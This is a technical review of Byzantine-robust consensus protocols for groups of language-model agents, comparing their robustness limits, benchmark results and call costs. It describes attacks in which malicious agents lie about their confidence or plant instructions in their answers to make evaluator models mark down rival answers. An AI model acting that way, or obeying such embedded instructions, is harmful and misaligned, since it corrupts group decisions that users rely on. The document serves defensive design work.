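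An ordinary median of the evaluators' total scores for each answer would have done better than either. Every honest evaluator gave the best answer at least 66 points and the Byzantine worker's answer at most 39. With an honest majority, the median stays within the range of the honest scores, so the best answer would still have scored higher than the Byzantine worker's even with seven Byzantine evaluators.

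The geometric median can fail earlier because honest evaluators disagree about the separate criteria. Each score list pulls the median towards itself with the same strength, regardless of distance. Seven identical Byzantine lists therefore pull with a strength of seven, while eight honest lists reach eight only if they all lie in the same direction from the Byzantine point. If one evaluator objects to the facts and another to the logic, their pulls partly cancel. If the combined honest pull at that point is seven or less, the median sits exactly on the Byzantine scores. This explanation is an inference, because Jo and Park publish only total scores for this example. It suggests adding up the five criteria before taking a median.

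### How far the median can move

A short proof gives a limit on the damage. Let *D* be the average distance of the honest score lists from their own mean, and let *x* be the distance from that mean to the geometric median. Compared with the honest mean, the geometric median can be closer to each Byzantine list by at most *x*. It is farther from the honest lists by at least *x* − 2*D* on average. Since the geometric median has the smallest total distance, (*n* − *f*)(*x* − 2*D*) cannot exceed *fx*, and therefore

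*x* ≤ 2*D*(*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*).

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) proves the same factor for machine learning, where a geometric median can combine updates from many computers. With eight honest evaluators, the factor is 2.3 for one Byzantine evaluator, 8 for six and 16 for seven.

These factors give only a loose limit when honest evaluators disagree as much as they did in Jo and Park's example. Their total scores for the Byzantine worker's answer ranged from 0 to 39, which makes *D* at least 6.2. The limit is then at least 14 with one Byzantine evaluator, 50 with six and 99 with seven. Two lists of five scores can be at most about 45 apart, so the limit doesn't exclude any possible result when there are six or more Byzantine evaluators.

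Other rules have tighter limits. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule based on the smallest ball that contains all the honest points. Whenever a majority is honest, the rule's result is within √2 times the ball's radius from its centre. For the geometric median, the paper gives a multiple that shrinks as the share of Byzantine members falls. Both limits loosen when honest evaluators disagree, because the ball grows.

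Limiting how far scores can move also does not guarantee the right ranking. Suppose five honest evaluators give a correct answer totals of 95, 90, 80, 60 and 50, and give a wrong answer totals of 77, 76, 75, 74 and 73. The correct answer leads with a median of 80 against 75. Two Byzantine evaluators then each give the correct answer 0 and the wrong one 100. The medians become 60 and 76, so the wrong answer wins even though both medians are still within the range of the honest scores.

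Honest evaluators can also misrank answers on their own. In Jo and Park's example, a wrong answer ranked fourth, ahead of two correct ones. If the three answers ranked above it had not arrived, the group would have returned the wrong one.

### What DecentLLMs assumes

DecentLLMs is safe only while messages arrive within the maximum delay that Jo and Park assume. If an attacker floods some evaluators' connections so that an answer reaches them after the deadline, honest evaluators may have different sets of answers and report different winners to the user. The same attack only delays PBFT, so a designer who expects it should hesitate to replace PBFT with DecentLLMs.

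Jo and Park also assume that most workers and most evaluators are honest. The median requires an honest majority of evaluators, but the selection step does not depend on how many workers are honest, so a single sound answer is enough if the evaluators recognise it.

That depends on the evaluators' scores being usable, which is the hardest assumption to check. Jo and Park acknowledge that the median is vulnerable when honest evaluators' scores vary widely. In their test, the Byzantine answers showed obvious signs of tampering, so most honest evaluators scored them low. A plausible false answer would be harder to reject. They suggest letting the evaluators debate to bring their scores closer, which would require more model calls.

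Another risk is that the prompt shows each evaluator all the answers at once. A Byzantine worker could put instructions in its answer to mark down the other answers. If most evaluators followed the instructions, taking the median would not correct the scores. Jo and Park's simulated attackers did not try this. Scoring each answer in a separate call would keep one worker's text out of the prompt used to score another's, but it would require many more calls.

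DecentLLMs still has two advantages over voting on one leader's proposal. Its delay did not grow with the number of Byzantine agents in Jo and Park's comparison, and it can consider every answer when it chooses. Both advantages depend on the assumptions above.

### Letting agents report their own confidence

CP-WBFT, described in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), asks each agent how confident it is instead of using separate evaluators. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, breaking ties by the number of supporters.

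An agent's reply can include its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. A small classifier can instead estimate confidence from the model's internal activations while the model writes the answer. Zheng and colleagues trained such classifiers on answers they had marked as right or wrong. The best ones correctly judged between 84% and 95% of test answers, depending on the model and the task.

CP-WBFT reportedly works even when six of seven agents are malicious. With the classifier and all agents connected to one another, the agents' average accuracy rose from 14.3% to 100% on both school mathematics and a safety test. This appears to exceed the classical limit of two Byzantine agents out of seven.

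But the six "malicious" agents in the classifier test were just weaker models following the protocol. They ran Llama 3 8B, while the honest agent ran Llama 3.1 8B. Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions per task to separate strong models from weak ones. Initial accuracy was exactly one in seven, so on average only one agent had the right answer. The test therefore shows that the classifier can find a correct answer among six honest mistakes, but not that the group can withstand six agents that lie.

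The version that asks models for their confidence did less well. On the mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the honest agent and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the other six, accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. For the group to start at 70%, the six supposedly malicious agents must have answered at least 65% correctly. On the safety test, which checks whether models answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 30%. It fell from 17.1% to 4.3% when all messages passed through a malicious agent at the centre.

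One agent that lies about its confidence can defeat the rule. Suppose A, B and C answer "covered" with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and D answers "not covered" with a false confidence of 1.0. A, B and C all adopt D's answer, so the group unanimously decides on "not covered".

The classifier does not prevent this on an open network, because an agent's owner can report any number and claim it came from the classifier. The method is safer when one trusted operator runs all the models and reads their activations directly. That operator could use it to find weak answers, but would need a different defence against agents with hostile owners.

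### Letting the receiver judge

Self-Anchored Consensus, the protocol in which Lee and colleagues have receivers do the scoring, works as follows:

1. Each agent writes an answer and uses its own model to score it from 0 to 1.
2. The agents send their answers to their neighbours, and each agent scores the answers it receives.
3. Each agent lists the answers that it scored below its own and discards up to *F* of the lowest. *F* is the designer's limit on faulty neighbours.
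4. The agent's model reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.
5. The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose *F* is three, and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and six other answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. It discards the three lowest and revises its answer using the other three.

The agents don't all need to be directly connected to one another. Lee and colleagues require a network in which, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. This prevents the filter from cutting the network into isolated parts. They also prove that an agent never keeps an answer that it scored lower than every answer from a reliable agent. These scores are the agent's own, so the proof does not guarantee that the answers it keeps are correct.

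The table adds three sets of questions to the earlier comparison with CP-WBFT, in which malicious agents claim full confidence. In each test, seven agents, all connected to one another, exchanged answers for six rounds. Four agents ran the stronger model, two ran the weaker one and one was malicious, except in the last row, where four ran the stronger model and three were malicious. The percentages are the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after the exchange.

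| Questions | Stronger and weaker models | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025, a maths competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
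| HMMT-25, a maths competition | GPT-5.6 Sol, no weaker model | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

Receiver scoring clearly withstands false confidence better. The gaps are large enough to be convincing even with only 30 questions, but a change of less than one point, as on the MATH problems, could easily be due to chance.

However, the attack was easy to detect. The malicious agents sent answers that a weak model had written for an unrelated question, which an agent should notice if it solves the problem before scoring, as the prompt requires. A false answer to the right question would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues list testing only one type of attack as a limitation.

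The protocol also protected strong agents more than it improved them. On the MATH problems, a strong agent was right 81% of the time before the exchange, and the honest agents' majority answer was right 78% of the time afterwards. On HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem alone but only 93% after six rounds with malicious agents. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 68% for a strong agent alone to 74.6% for the honest majority. An operator who knows which model is strongest, and can trust the agent running it, may do nearly as well by asking that agent once.

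Despite its name, Self-Anchored Consensus does not guarantee a shared decision. After six rounds on the MATH problems, the strong agents were right 78% of the time and the weak ones 34%, so honest agents often ended with different answers. The protocol has no quorum to choose between them. A group that must act on one answer has to hold a further vote and protect it against Byzantine agents.

Lee and colleagues consider DecentLLMs brittle when evaluators' scores vary widely, as Jo and Park themselves warn. They also object that every worker must be able to reach every evaluator. This could seriously restrict robots with short-range radios, but it hardly matters for seven agents on the internet.

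They wrongly describe DecentLLMs' filter as a geometric mean, which would be far weaker. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a single zero from a Byzantine evaluator would reduce the result to zero. They did not test DecentLLMs, so their results don't show which design is more accurate.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their own protocol also depends on good scoring. An overconfident agent may score its wrong answer at 0.95 and the correct answers it receives at 0.3. It then discards up to three correct answers and is likely to keep its own. In their protocol, a bad scorer mainly harms its own answer, whereas in DecentLLMs its scores count toward the whole group's decision.

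### Filtering numbers before the model sees them

The number game that Anand and Pappas tested shows why a leaderless group should not leave the whole procedure to its models. By the 3*f* + 1 rule, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven Byzantine ones. The prompted agents often failed with only two Byzantine agents, and sometimes with none. This is consistent with the theory, which establishes that a suitable procedure exists but not that a language model will follow one when asked to reach agreement.

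The failures occurred at more than one setting for the randomness of the model's output. At the highest setting, the agents agreed in none of the ten games with two Byzantine agents and none of the ten with four. After Anand and Pappas added their filter, the agents agreed in ten games with two Byzantine agents and nine with four.

The filter sorts the proposals and removes the *f* lowest and the *f* highest. Suppose five honest agents propose 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20, and two Byzantine agents propose 0 and 50. Removing two values from each end leaves 12, 15 and 18. Whatever the two Byzantine agents propose, the remaining values lie within the range of the honest proposals, because the filter removes as many values from each end as there are Byzantine agents.

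The designer doesn't need to know the exact number of Byzantine agents. Anand and Pappas set the filter for six when there were none, two or four, and all the games still ended in agreement. Setting the filter too high discards honest values, but the values that remain are close together.

Anand and Pappas also tested a network in which agents saw only their neighbours' proposals. A check of every possible division of the network showed that the classical conditions held for up to four Byzantine agents. In that range, agents without the filter already agreed often, so the filter added little. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's dense connections. Density cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter helped a great deal in a fully connected network, which is denser still.

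This filter needs values that code can sort, so it cannot remove extreme texts. A group could apply it to scores instead. With seven evaluators, two of them possibly Byzantine, code could drop the two lowest and two highest totals for each answer and average the other three. Like the median, this keeps each score within the range the honest evaluators gave but does not guarantee the right ranking.

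### Counting model calls

The designs differ widely in how many model calls they need, even when nothing goes wrong. In the table, a call is one prompt and its reply, whatever their length, and Byzantine agents' calls are included. Each failed leader makes a proposal, and all the followers judge it before rejecting it. For DecentLLMs, *w* is the number of workers and *e* is the number of evaluators.

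| Design | Model calls | With seven agents |
|---|---|---|
| Leader writes an answer, followers judge it | *n* per attempt | 7, or 21 if two attempts fail first |
| Trusted MultiLLMN, where followers also write an answer in every attempt | 2*n* − 1 per attempt | 13, or 39 if two attempts fail first |
| All agents write once, then vote on one leader's answer at a time | *n*, plus *n* − 1 per attempt | 13, or 25 if two attempts fail first |
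| CP-WBFT, with confidence stated in the reply | *n* | 7 |
| DecentLLMs | *w* + *e* | 14 if all seven agents do both jobs |
| Self-Anchored Consensus, *T* rounds | *n*(1 + 2*T*) | 21 for one round, 49 for three, 91 for six |

The figure for DecentLLMs assumes that each evaluator scores all the answers in one call, as in Jo and Park's prompt. Their example with ten workers and nine evaluators therefore takes 19 calls. With seven workers and seven evaluators, scoring each answer in a separate call would raise the total from 14 to 56.

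Lee and colleagues also assume that an agent scores all the answers in one call, but the scoring prompt they print handles a single answer. If each answer is scored in a separate call, each agent needs eight calls per round, seven to score the answers (including its own) and one to revise. Three rounds then take 175 calls instead of 49.

Consensus with a leader takes fewer calls than DecentLLMs when proposals usually pass. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a leader with a simple vote takes *n*/*p* calls on average. DecentLLMs takes 2*n* if the same agents write and evaluate, so the leader takes fewer whenever *p* is above one half. With two Byzantine agents among seven, and honest leaders that always succeed, the averages are 9.8 calls with a leader and 14 without.

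A strict voting rule can reverse this. In the earlier example of ten agents, three of them hostile, a quality vote needed 5.5 attempts on average. Even if all agents kept their first answers, those attempts would take about 60 calls, compared with 20 for DecentLLMs.

A leader has a larger advantage in the number of texts agents must read. In a group of seven, six followers each read one answer per attempt. In DecentLLMs, seven evaluators each read seven answers, for a total of 49 readings. The followers in the leader-driven group could go through eight attempts and still read fewer than 49 answers. Three rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus require 147 readings for scoring alone. For long reports, this difference may matter more than the number of calls.

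A leaderless group can also be slower on average. In the running example of ten agents with a 120-second timeout, suppose all ten are assigned to both write and evaluate, but three are silent. DecentLLMs waits out the full timeout twice, once for answers and once for scores, so every question takes about 240 seconds until the operator removes the silent agents. A leader-driven group that picks leaders in random order takes 105 seconds on average and 420 at worst. For speed, the leaderless design is therefore better only if the operator cares more about the worst case than the average.

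The leader's advantage is greatest when ordinary code can check a proposal. If the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, followers can run the tests without calling a model. Each attempt by the leader then takes one model call, while seven workers writing in parallel make seven. Three attempts in a row would take three calls, although they would take longer than seven answers written at once.

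A group can also combine the two approaches by starting with a leader and scoring all the answers only if the first proposal fails. With seven agents, the first attempt takes seven calls. If it fails, the other six agents write answers and all seven score them, for a total of 20 calls. If two agents are Byzantine and honest leaders always succeed, the average is 10.7 calls. That is about one more than with repeated leaders, but the group never has a second bad leader. These figures are inferred from the call counts and assume that the scoring stage always produces a decision.
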